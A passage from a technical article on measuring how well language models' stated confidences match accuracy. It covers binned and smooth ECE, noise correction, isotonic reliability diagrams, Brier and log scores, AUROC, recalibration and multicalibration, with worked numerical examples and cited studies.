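With a limited number of claims, binning also has the opposite effect. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds $n$ claims with confidence $p$. The share true will rarely be exactly $p$. It varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

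$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

For ten claims at 0.8, this is about 0.10 (the exact figure is 0.097), so a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by about ten percentage points. The false gap shrinks to 0.05 with 40 claims in the bin, 0.03 with 100, and 0.01 with 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many claims.

Adding more equal-sized bins to avoid cancellation doesn't help, because part of the resulting rise in ECE is noise. Chance pushes the share of correct claims above the average confidence in some bins and below it in others. ECE averages the absolute differences, so these errors add up instead of cancelling. If a calibrated model makes 100 claims with confidences near 0.8, the expected ECE is about 0.03 with one bin, 0.07 with five, 0.10 with ten and 0.13 with twenty.

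A calibrated model with the same confidences as the running example would have an expected ECE of 0.05. The observed ECE is 0.09, but a calibrated model would score at least that high in about 6% of such tests. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than the result at 0.95 alone, even after allowing for the choice among three levels, because the ECE combines the precise measurement at 0.95 with two noisy ones.

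A tester can use simulation to estimate the ECE that a calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. In each of a few thousand runs, the tester keeps the model's confidences, replaces each label with a random one that is true with the stated probability, and computes the ECE.

### Where the bins begin and end

Most evaluators use 10, 15 or 20 bins. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of claims, so their widths vary.

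Models are often very confident, so with equal-width bins, the top one or two bins can contain most of the data. The ECE then depends almost entirely on those bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin can cancel. The bottom bins may hold only a handful of claims each and contribute mostly noise. Equal-count bins divide the crowded region more finely and guarantee a minimum number of claims in each bin, but in sparse regions they can become very wide and combine claims with quite different confidences.

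Nixon and colleagues compared the two schemes on an image classifier. They ranked eight recalibration methods by calibration error, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins in turn. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins, where 1 would mean that the number of bins did not affect the ranking. Equal-count bins gave more stable rankings, but a tester could not ignore the number of bins under either scheme.

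Language models tend to state round numbers, which creates a problem that smoothly varying confidences don't have. A value such as 0.9 lies exactly on the edge between two equal-width bins. Kängsepp and colleagues include the lower edge in each bin, which puts 0.9 with the claims above it. Kumar and colleagues describe bins that include the upper edge, which puts it with the claims below. With invented data where most claims have a confidence of 0.9, the difference is large:

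| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |

If the 60 claims at 0.90 join those at 0.95, the combined bin has a mean confidence of 0.9125 and a share true of 0.8375, and the ECE is 0.08. If they join the claims at 0.85 instead, the overconfidence at 0.90 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.85, and the ECE is 0.04. The model, the claims and the number of bins are the same in both calculations. Computer rounding can also change which bin a claim falls in. In many programming languages, 7 × 0.1 evaluates to slightly more than 0.7, so a claim at 0.7 can fall into the bin below the one meant to include it.

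Repeated values also cause problems for equal-count bins. Dividing the running example into four bins of 25 splits the 50 claims at 0.95 arbitrarily between two bins. If each bin gets 21 true claims, both gaps are 0.11. If the data file lists the true claims first, one bin has 25 true claims and the other 17, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.27, which average 0.16. To avoid this, claims with the same confidence should always go in the same bin.

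When a model uses only a few confidence values, the simplest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the running example. This avoids having to choose bin edges, and gaps at different confidences can't cancel within a bin. Values that occur only a few times still produce noisy gaps.

### Isotonic reliability diagrams

For confidences that take many values, Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. They assume that the share true never falls as confidence rises, and find the curve that fits the labels best under that condition. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The calculation uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is short enough to do by hand. Take 40 invented claims:

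| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Share after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The share of true claims falls from 0.8 to 0.6 between confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, which violates the assumption. The algorithm merges those two groups, giving 14 true claims out of 20, or 0.7. It then checks the merged group against its neighbours and would merge again if there were another fall, but there isn't one, so it stops. Each merged group appears in the diagram as a horizontal segment, which is in effect a bin.

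With four separate bins, the ECE of these claims is 0.075. The average distance between the isotonic curve and the diagonal is only 0.025, because isotonic regression treats the fall in accuracy as noise.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, to show why the choice of bins matters. Diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins look very different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike near a forecast of 0.25 that comes from a sparsely filled bin. The isotonic diagram has no such spike and doesn't require choosing a number of bins. In simulations with known probabilities, it also estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning scheme they tried, at every sample size.

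The running example needs no pooling because its shares already rise with confidence, from 0.45 to 0.70 to 0.84. The isotonic diagram therefore has the same three points, and the average distance is still 0.09. In Nixon and colleagues' case, the method keeps the two groups separate and recovers the full error of 0.465.

The assumption that the curve rises is usually reasonable, but it can fail when confidence comes from agreement between repeated answers. The claims with full agreement include mistakes that the model makes every time. If these mistakes are common enough, claims at 1.0 could be true less often than claims at 0.9. An isotonic diagram would hide this drop by flattening it into a horizontal segment, whereas a binned diagram would show it if each bin contained enough claims.

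The method still fits some noise. For example, if the few most confident claims all happen to be true, the curve ends at 1. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that binned ECE has the same weakness, because it also fits a curve to the test data and measures how far that curve is from the diagonal. A tester can therefore choose the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the diagram on part of the claims with different numbers of bins and keeping the number whose diagram best predicts the labels of the rest. In their experiments, isotonic curves and two families of smooth curves were typically closer to the true calibration curve than binned diagrams were.

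### Subtracting the noise

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction that meteorologists had developed earlier. It works on squared gaps. In a bin with a single confidence value, the squared gap is on average the real squared gap plus the variance of the share true. The data give an unbiased estimate of that variance, so the tester can subtract it:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}}^2 = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2 - \frac{\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

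The square root of the result is comparable to an ECE, though it gives more weight to large gaps. For the running example:

| Confidence | Squared gap | Correction | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0121 | 0.0027 | 0.0094 | 0.0047 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0072 | −0.0047 | −0.0014 |
| 0.55 | 0.0100 | 0.0130 | −0.0030 | −0.0006 |
| All claims | | | | 0.0027 |

Without the correction, the weighted squared gaps add up to 0.0088, whose square root is 0.094. With it, the total is 0.0027 and the root is 0.051. At 0.75 and 0.55, the squared gaps are smaller than chance alone would produce on average, so the corrected terms are negative. The tester keeps them because they offset bins where chance made the gap too large, and replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back. If the total is negative, the tester reports an error of 0.

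Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of claims needed for a reasonably accurate estimate grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than the number of bins itself. This guarantee requires that no bin contain too few claims, which is one reason they use equal-count bins. They also propose a correction for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, but support it only with experiments.

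Subtracting the noise does not correct for cancellation. In the case with 450 wrong and 550 right predictions in one bin, the corrected estimate is 0. The subtraction also removes only the chance error from having few claims, not errors in the labels.

### An interval for the calibration error

The corrected estimate of 0.051 is still uncertain. The usual way to measure that uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many new data sets from the original one, allowing repeats, and measures how much the score varies. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, show that the bootstrap can be misleading for the root-mean-square error. In simulations with 100 data points, 90% bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less often when that error was small. One reason is that the resampled data contain duplicates, which make random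 gaps look like consistent ones.

Their estimator multiplies the errors, $y - p$, of every pair of different claims in the same bin. For a calibrated model, the errors average 0, and so do the products. When all the claims in each bin have the same confidence, the result is identical to that of Kumar and colleagues' formula.

An interval for the expected calibration error is difficult to derive because the estimate's random variation shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the model is calibrated, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if it is not. Sun and colleagues derive both cases and combine them into one interval, which never extends below 0 and includes 0 whenever the estimate is small enough to be due to chance.

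Their approach gives a 90% interval of roughly 0 to 0.12 for the root-mean-square error in the running example. This is only a guide, because their theory assumes many bins and confidences spread over the whole range. Like the simpler calculation above, the interval indicates that the overall score is weak evidence of miscalibration.

They also tested four language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics, using the confidences that the models stated:

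| Model | ECE with 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.373 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.139 | No |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | No |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.072 | No |

With 100 questions, an ECE of 0.139 is compatible with perfect calibration, though many papers would call it poor. It is also compatible with substantial miscalibration, so the test doesn't show that the last three models are calibrated. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any real model, since none is perfectly calibrated, and then only the size of the error is informative.

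The interval rests on independent data points. Separate exam questions come reasonably close to that, but claims from one long answer do not.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Even with unlimited data, ECE has the flaw that a tiny change in confidence can greatly change the score. Suppose a model gives every claim a confidence of 0.5 and half of them are true. Its ECE is 0. If the confidence of every true claim rises to 0.501 and that of every false claim falls to 0.499, a reader wouldn't notice the difference, but the ECE jumps to 0.499 because all the claims at 0.501 are true and all those at 0.499 are false. ECE is therefore discontinuous, and *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where the jumps occur. Binning hides the jump if both values fall in the same bin, but ten equal-width bins have an edge at 0.5, so the jump remains.

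Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a sliding average. At every point $t$ from 0 to 1, they average the errors $y - p$ of all the claims, giving more weight to those with confidences near $t$. The score adds up the sizes of these averages:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A narrow curve acts like many small bins and a wide one like a few large bins, so the score could depend on the choice of width just as it depended on the choice of bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width at which the score equals the width itself, and that value is the smooth ECE. There is only one such width because the score never rises as the width grows.

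Their justification is that the score should measure how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated, rather than how large the gaps are. They prove that the smooth ECE is small if and only if small changes to the confidences would be enough to calibrate them. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, moving every confidence by 0.001 restores perfect calibration, and the smooth ECE is about 0.02.

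The measures can be compared on the running example and on the case by Nixon and colleagues:

| Measure | Running example | 450 wrong at 0.52, 550 right at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| Average distance from isotonic curve | 0.090 | 0.465 |
| Noise-corrected root-mean-square gap, ten bins | 0.051 | 0 |
| Smooth ECE | 0.090 | 0.10 |

The isotonic result for the second case follows the definition of ECE strictly, because none of the claims at 0.52 are true and all of those at 0.58 are. But moving all the confidences by 0.03, to 0.55, would make the model calibrated, so it is close to calibrated by Błasiok and Nakkiran's standard. The smooth ECE is between the two extremes. Only the binned figures, which show almost no miscalibration, are hard to defend on either view.

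Smooth ECE doesn't remove sampling noise, so a calibrated model still gets a positive score on a small test. The running example has a smooth ECE of 0.09, the same as its ordinary ECE, because smoothing changes the total only where overconfident and underconfident claims are close enough to offset each other. Błasiok and Nakkiran's software adds bootstrap intervals, which need the same caution as others for calibration scores.

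The method also produces a reliability diagram with a continuous curve, whose thickness shows how many predictions lie at each confidence. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses such a curve to check a binned diagram, and the two mostly agree. A feature that appears in both is unlikely to come from the placement of the bins. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticises the smoothed diagram for leaving out sharpness, which is how far the confidences spread from the base rate. The paper found that choosing between two recalibration methods was much harder without sharpness.

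### What to report with an ECE

Lane's review covers 82 calibration metrics, and even plain binned ECE varies with its settings. A figure such as "ECE 0.09" is reproducible only if the tester also gives those settings, including the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, which bin a value on an edge belongs to, and how tied values are handled. The tester should also say whether the gaps are absolute or squared and whether they subtracted the noise.

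The number of claims in each bin matters as much as the total, because it determines how much of the score could be chance. The number of answers matters too, since 100 claims from 10 answers contain less information than 100 claims from 100 answers. Finally, a score means little without the ECE that a calibrated model would get on the same test. For the running example, a sufficient statement would be:

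> The ECE is 0.09, calculated as the mean absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with no noise correction. Each of the three confidence values has its own bin, and the bins contain 50, 30 and 20 claims. The 100 claims come from 10 answers. If the claims were independent, a calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ECE of 0.05 and an ECE of 0.09 or more in 6% of tests.

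The tester must also describe how the claims, confidences and labels were made, because these choices can change the result more than the choice of bins does. Ideally, the tester also publishes every claim's confidence and label, and the answer the claim came from, so that others can recompute the score with different bins.

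## Sharpness, resolution and ranking

If all 100 claims in the running example had a confidence of 0.72, the base rate, the ECE would be 0, but the confidences wouldn't help a reader find errors. A reader with time to check 20 claims would have to pick them at random and would find five or six false ones on average, because 28 of the 100 are false. With the original confidences, the reader could check the 20 claims at 0.55 and find 11 false ones, even though their ECE is higher, at 0.09.

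Weather forecasters can also pass a calibration check while ignoring current conditions. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting. One forecaster made ideal use of the current state of the atmosphere, and another issued the same long-run distribution every time. The histogram used in a common calibration check should be flat, and it was essentially flat for both. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

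### Sharpness and resolution

*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever happens afterwards. A sharp forecast of wind speed, for example, gives a narrow range. For claims, which are either true or false, a simple measure is the average squared distance between the confidences and the base rate $\bar{y}$:

$$\text{sharpness} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b - \bar{y})^2$$

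Here each confidence value has its own bin. The formula uses the labels only to find the base rate, so its result does not depend on which claims are true.

*Resolution* is how far the share true differs between claims with different confidences. The usual measure comes from Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and it has the share true where the formula above has the confidence:

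$$\text{resolution} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2$$

The table compares five ways of giving confidences to the 100 claims in the running example:

| Confidences | ECE | Sharpness | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.0325 | 0.0219 |
| Recalibrated: 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.0219 | 0.0219 |
| 0.72 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for every claim | 0.28 | 0.0784 | 0 |
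| 0.99 for a random half, 0.45 for the rest | 0.27 | 0.0729 | 0 |

The last two rows are sharp but have no resolution. A model that states every claim without hedging is as sharp as possible at the high end, but its confidences can't be used to tell which claims are false. In the last row, the confidences vary a lot, but 36 of the 50 claims in each half are true, so a claim at 0.45 is just as likely to be true as one at 0.99.

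If a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of claims that are true at each confidence level equals that confidence, so sharpness and resolution are the same number. Without calibration, a model can be sharp just by stating extreme confidences, even if they are unrelated to which claims are true. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two terms, and Lane gives "sharpness" as another name for resolution.

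Some resolution appears by chance, just as some calibration error does. If the three confidence levels in the running example had the same true accuracy, the resolution would still average about 0.004. If the claims were also independent, a value as high as 0.0219 would occur only about four times in a thousand. The evidence that these confidences carry information is therefore stronger than the evidence from the ECE that they are miscalibrated.

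### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

To see how it splits into parts, take a bin in which every claim has confidence $\bar{p}_b$ and a share $\bar{y}_b$ is true. The true claims each contribute $(1-\bar{p}_b)^2$ and the false ones $\bar{p}_b^2$, so the average in the bin is

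$$\bar{y}_b(1-\bar{p}_b)^2 + (1-\bar{y}_b)\bar{p}_b^2 = (\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2 + \bar{y}_b(1-\bar{y}_b)$$

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that remains when the confidence exactly matches the share true, because individual claims are still either true or false. Averaged over all bins, this second term equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ minus the resolution, since the bins' shares average out to the base rate. The result is

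$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a low value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is largest, at 0.25, when half of the claims are true. For the running example:

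| Confidence | Share of all claims | Share true | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.00605 | 0.00720 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00075 | 0.00012 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.00200 | 0.01458 |
| All claims | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.00880 | 0.02190 |

The uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, and the Brier score is 0.0088 − 0.0219 + 0.2016 = 0.1885. The constant model has no reliability error and no resolution, so its score is 0.2016. The original confidences have a better Brier score but a worse ECE. Two-thirds of their resolution comes from the 20 claims at 0.55. The claims at 0.75 add almost no resolution, because the proportion of them that are true is close to the base rate.

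Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* shows that the same three terms come from comparing the scores of three sets of confidences: the original ones (0.1885), the recalibrated ones (0.1797) and the constant (0.2016). Reliability is how much recalibration would lower the score (0.1885 − 0.1797), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated confidences score than the constant (0.2016 − 0.1797).

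The split is exact only if all the claims in a bin have the same confidence. In the earlier case of 450 false predictions at 0.52 and 550 true ones at 0.58, a single bin gives a reliability of almost 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.2475, but the actual Brier score is 0.2187. As Siegert explains, the three terms combine to give the score that the model would get if it replaced each confidence with its bin's average confidence. Adding a fourth term, the difference between that score and the actual one, makes the split exact.

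Giving each confidence its own bin doesn't help when nearly all the confidences differ. Every bin then holds one claim, so the share of true claims in it is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty. Lane points out that reliability is then the Brier score itself, so the decomposition provides no information. A tester can instead fit a smooth recalibration curve, for example by logistic regression, and compute the terms as differences between scores, as Siegert does.

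### Why honest confidences score best

A score is *proper* if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating the probability it believes. It is *strictly proper* if the forecaster expects to do worse by stating any other probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these terms for scores where higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses scores where lower is better, as with the Brier score.

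The Brier score is strictly proper, by the same algebra as before. If a claim has probability $q$ of being true and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model controls only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$.

Some plausible scores, such as the average absolute difference between confidence and label, do not give the lowest expected penalty for stating the true probability. For a claim with a 0.72 chance of being true, stating 0.72 gives an expected penalty of 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.40, while stating 1 gives only 0.28. A model trained to minimize this penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever a claim was more likely true than false.

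A different weakness of ECE is that it doesn't reward informative confidences. With unlimited claims, the recalibrated confidences of 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45 would score 0, and so would the constant 0.72. On a small test, the informative confidences may even score worse. If these probabilities were exactly right, the average ECE on 100 new claims would be about 0.06 for the three values and 0.04 for the constant, because smaller bins produce more noise.

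The *log score* is also strictly proper. The penalty is $-\ln p$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a false one, and the score is the average penalty. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is 0 only where $p = q$.

The log score penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the model in the running example had stated 0.99 where it stated 0.95:

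| Confidences | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.189 | 0.588 |
| More extreme: 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.194 | 0.699 |
| 0.72 for every claim | 0.202 | 0.593 |

The more extreme model still beats the constant by the Brier score but is much worse by the log score. Both scores are proper, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores rank the ideal forecaster best but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. The choice of score should depend on how much harm a confident error would do.

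The log score is often impractical when confidence comes from agreement between repeated answers. If all the answers support a false claim, its confidence is 1 and the log score is infinite, regardless of the other claims. Lane adds that a single wrong label can have a similar effect. The Brier score limits the penalty for any one claim to 1.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty to proper scores in general. For the log score of the original confidences, reliability is 0.047, resolution is 0.052 and uncertainty is 0.593. Miscalibration therefore cancels about 90% of the benefit of resolution, compared with 40% under the Brier score.

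Testers sometimes report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Relative to a constant forecast of 0.72, the running example has a Brier skill score of (0.2016 − 0.1885) / 0.2016 = 0.065. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the problem shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

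### Ranking true claims above false ones

Sometimes the reader just needs to know which claims to check first. For that, only the order of the confidences matters. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half.

The running example has 72 true and 28 false claims, which make 2,016 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 1,071 pairs, the false claim has the higher confidence in 321, and the two are tied in 624. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,071 + 312) / 2,016 = 0.69. Every pair is a tie for the constant model, so its AUROC is 0.5.

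Almost a third of the pairs in the running example are tied, so the rule for ties matters. Counting them as losses would give 0.53, and counting them as wins would give 0.84. A model that states only a few round numbers will always have many ties.

The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, a tester gradually lowers a confidence cutoff and, at each step, plots the share of true claims above it against the share of false claims above it. In the running example, the shares at a cutoff of 0.95 are 58% of the true claims (42 of 72) and 29% of the false ones (8 of 28). At 0.75, they are 88% and 61%. The area under the straight lines joining these points is again 0.69.

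AUROC and resolution usually rise together, but only AUROC depends on whether the more confident claims are the more accurate ones. Suppose the model gave 0.55 to the claims now at 0.95, and 0.95 to those now at 0.55. The resolution would still be 0.0219, because the three groups would differ in accuracy as much as before. The AUROC would fall to 0.31, and a reader who checked the least confident claims first would start with those more likely to be correct.

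AUROC also averages over every possible cutoff, including many that no reader would use. If the reader plans to keep a certain share of the claims and discard the rest, accuracy at that *coverage* answers the question more directly:

| Claims kept | Coverage | True claims kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.95 | 50% | 42 | 0.84 |
| Confidence of 0.75 or more | 80% | 63 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 72 | 0.72 |

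The constant model's expected accuracy is 0.72 at any coverage. Ties also make accuracy ambiguous at some coverages. To keep 60% of the claims, the tester has to choose 10 of the 30 at 0.75, and the accuracy can range from 0.72 to 0.87 depending on which 10 are chosen. Breaking the ties at random gives 0.82 on average.

Both measures, as calculated here, pool claims from all the answers, so a good result may partly come from separating easy subjects from hard ones.

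### What recalibration can and cannot change

Replacing the confidence values 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45 reduces the ECE from 0.09 to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.69. A strictly increasing rescaling never changes the AUROC, because it keeps every pair of claims in the same order and creates no ties. It also leaves resolution unchanged if each confidence value has its own bin. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a forecaster can in principle always correct reliability afterwards by statistical means, but that this cannot improve resolution.

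Recalibration with bins can make the ranking worse. If a tester puts the claims at 0.95 and 0.75 in one bin, all 80 get a confidence of 63/80, or 0.79, and the other 20 get 0.45. The ECE is 0, as it was with three values. But the AUROC drops from 0.69 to 0.63 and the resolution from 0.0219 to 0.0182, because the two upper groups now have the same confidence. Merging groups can also raise the AUROC, if the model had ranked them in the wrong order.

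In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give a real example of an increasing rescaling. Their method compares the probability a language model assigns to a claim's words after a prompt describing factual statements with the probability it assigns after a prompt describing non-factual ones. A claim that is more probable after the first prompt gets a higher score. They converted the scores to confidences in two ways, by scaling them linearly to fit between 0 and 1 and by applying an S-shaped curve. The average ECE was 0.145 with the linear scaling and 0.115 with the curve. The AUROC was 0.689 with both, and the Brier score was slightly worse with the curve, at 0.241 instead of 0.239.

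### Low calibration error with little resolution

Srey and colleagues tested their method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The statements are translations of one another, so differences between languages don't come from differences in subject. The researchers used 12 pairs of small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and compared the method with nine others. These are three of the averages:

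| Language and source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, contrast between prompts | 0.060 | 0.58 | 0.248 |
| English, contrast between prompts | 0.158 | 0.78 | 0.231 |
| English, probability of the statement's words | 0.123 | 0.55 | 0.263 |

In Hindi, the method separates true statements from false ones only a little better than guessing, even though its ECE is less than half of what it is in English. About half of the statements are true, and the method's Brier score in Hindi is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

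Srey and colleagues attribute the low error partly to "confidence compression". If a model can hardly tell true statements from false ones, the share of statements that are true is close to 0.5 at every confidence level, so confidences squeezed towards 0.5 are well calibrated. The same confidences would be badly calibrated for a model that could tell true from false, because the shares would be much further from 0.5.

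The English confidences are also easier to improve. The reliability term of their Brier score is at least the square of the ECE, or about 0.025, so accurate recalibration would lower the score from 0.231 to about 0.21 or less. Rescaling the Hindi confidences with any increasing function would leave their AUROC at 0.58.

The third row shows how ECE can lead a tester to choose the wrong method within one language. In English, the plain probability of the words had a lower ECE than the contrast method, but its ranking was close to chance and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant prediction of 0.5.

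Additional training had a similar effect. With the contrast method, base models had an average ECE of 0.140 and an AUROC of 0.736. The versions trained to follow instructions and prompted in a chat format had an ECE of 0.088 and an AUROC of 0.652. Their calibration was better, but measuring calibration alone would have missed the decline in ranking.

All these results are for short statements that the tested models did not write. Srey and colleagues also had a model write biographies, but for those they measured the share of claims that were true, not the calibration of the model's confidences. Because the compression effect follows from the arithmetic, it can also occur in long answers, though this study doesn't show how often it does.

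### A claim-based method with a mixed result

Abbasli and colleagues report a similar conflict on trivia questions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A baseline that used the probability of the answer's words had an ECE of 0.090, an AUROC of 0.765 and a Brier score of 0.163. Their method, which splits each response into claims, cut the ECE to 0.006, but the AUROC fell to 0.623 and the Brier score rose to 0.208. The new confidences matched actual accuracy more closely but were less useful for deciding which outputs to distrust.

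These figures need careful interpretation because the questions call for short answers, and the responses contained only three to five claims on average. The baseline also starts from one confidence value per answer, whereas the new method starts from separate claims. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases.

Some of the other entries are hard to explain. Abbasli and colleagues applied two standard rescaling methods, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, to five models on two sets of questions. Temperature scaling always preserves the order of the confidences, and Platt scaling does so unless the fitted slope is zero or negative, so the AUROC should normally stay the same. It did in seven of the ten combinations of model and question set, but changed in the other three. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it fell from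 0.532 to 0.505 with temperature scaling and 0.495 with Platt scaling, although another measure of ranking, the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, remained at 0.523. For GPT-4 on questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 0.833 to above 0.91 with both methods. Something other than an increasing rescaling must have affected these results.

The Brier decomposition also shows that two figures for DeepSeek-R1 in the table of results, an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307, cannot describe the same confidences and labels. The uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, and an ECE that small makes the reliability term almost zero. Even allowing for variation within the ten bins, the Brier score could not be higher than about 0.304. Anyone who has both figures can run this check without access to the data.

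### Calibrated overall, wrong in every group

Recalibration can leave a model underconfident about famous people and overconfident about obscure ones. The recalibrated running example has 30 claims at 0.70, of which 21 are true, so the ECE is 0. Suppose that 15 of the claims are about famous people and 14 of those are true, while the other 15 are about obscure people and only 7 are true. The model is then underconfident by 0.23 about the famous people and overconfident by 0.23 about the obscure ones.

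Lane describes a *grouping diagram* that can reveal such cases. It splits each bin of a reliability diagram into two groups, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible, and plots both. The tester needs information about each case besides its confidence, such as how well known the person is.

In 2018, computer scientists proposed a stricter standard called *multicalibration*, which requires a model to be calibrated within each group on a list as well as overall. The groups can overlap, so a claim might belong to the groups "women", "scientists" and "women scientists" at once. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, use a definition that allows a small error $\alpha$. For every group $g$ on the list,

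$$P(g)\; E\big[(E[y \mid p, g] - p)^2 \mid g\big] < \alpha$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of claims that belong to the group. The expectation is the reliability term, calculated only within the group. Because the formula multiplies it by the group's size, small groups can have larger errors. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, the typical gap must stay below 0.045 in a group with half of the claims, but it can reach 0.32 in a group with 1% of them.

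Liu and Wu were the first to apply multicalibration to claims from long answers. They had two small models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people. They took the names from the short answers to real Google queries and from the Wikipedia articles paired with those queries. They formed 77 groups from single attributes and pairs of attributes in Wikidata, a public database. A language model split the biographies into claims and labelled each claim. They fitted each recalibration method on 80% of the people, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

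They compared ordinary Platt scaling with a version that also takes account of groups. Ordinary Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the confidence. The group-aware version adds a term for each group, which moves the confidences of that group's claims up or down. For Llama's claims, with agreement between repeated answers as the starting confidence, the results were:

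| Confidences | Typical gap, all claims | Typical gap, worst group | Brier score, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.475 |
| Platt scaling | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.152 |
| Platt scaling with groups | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.143 |

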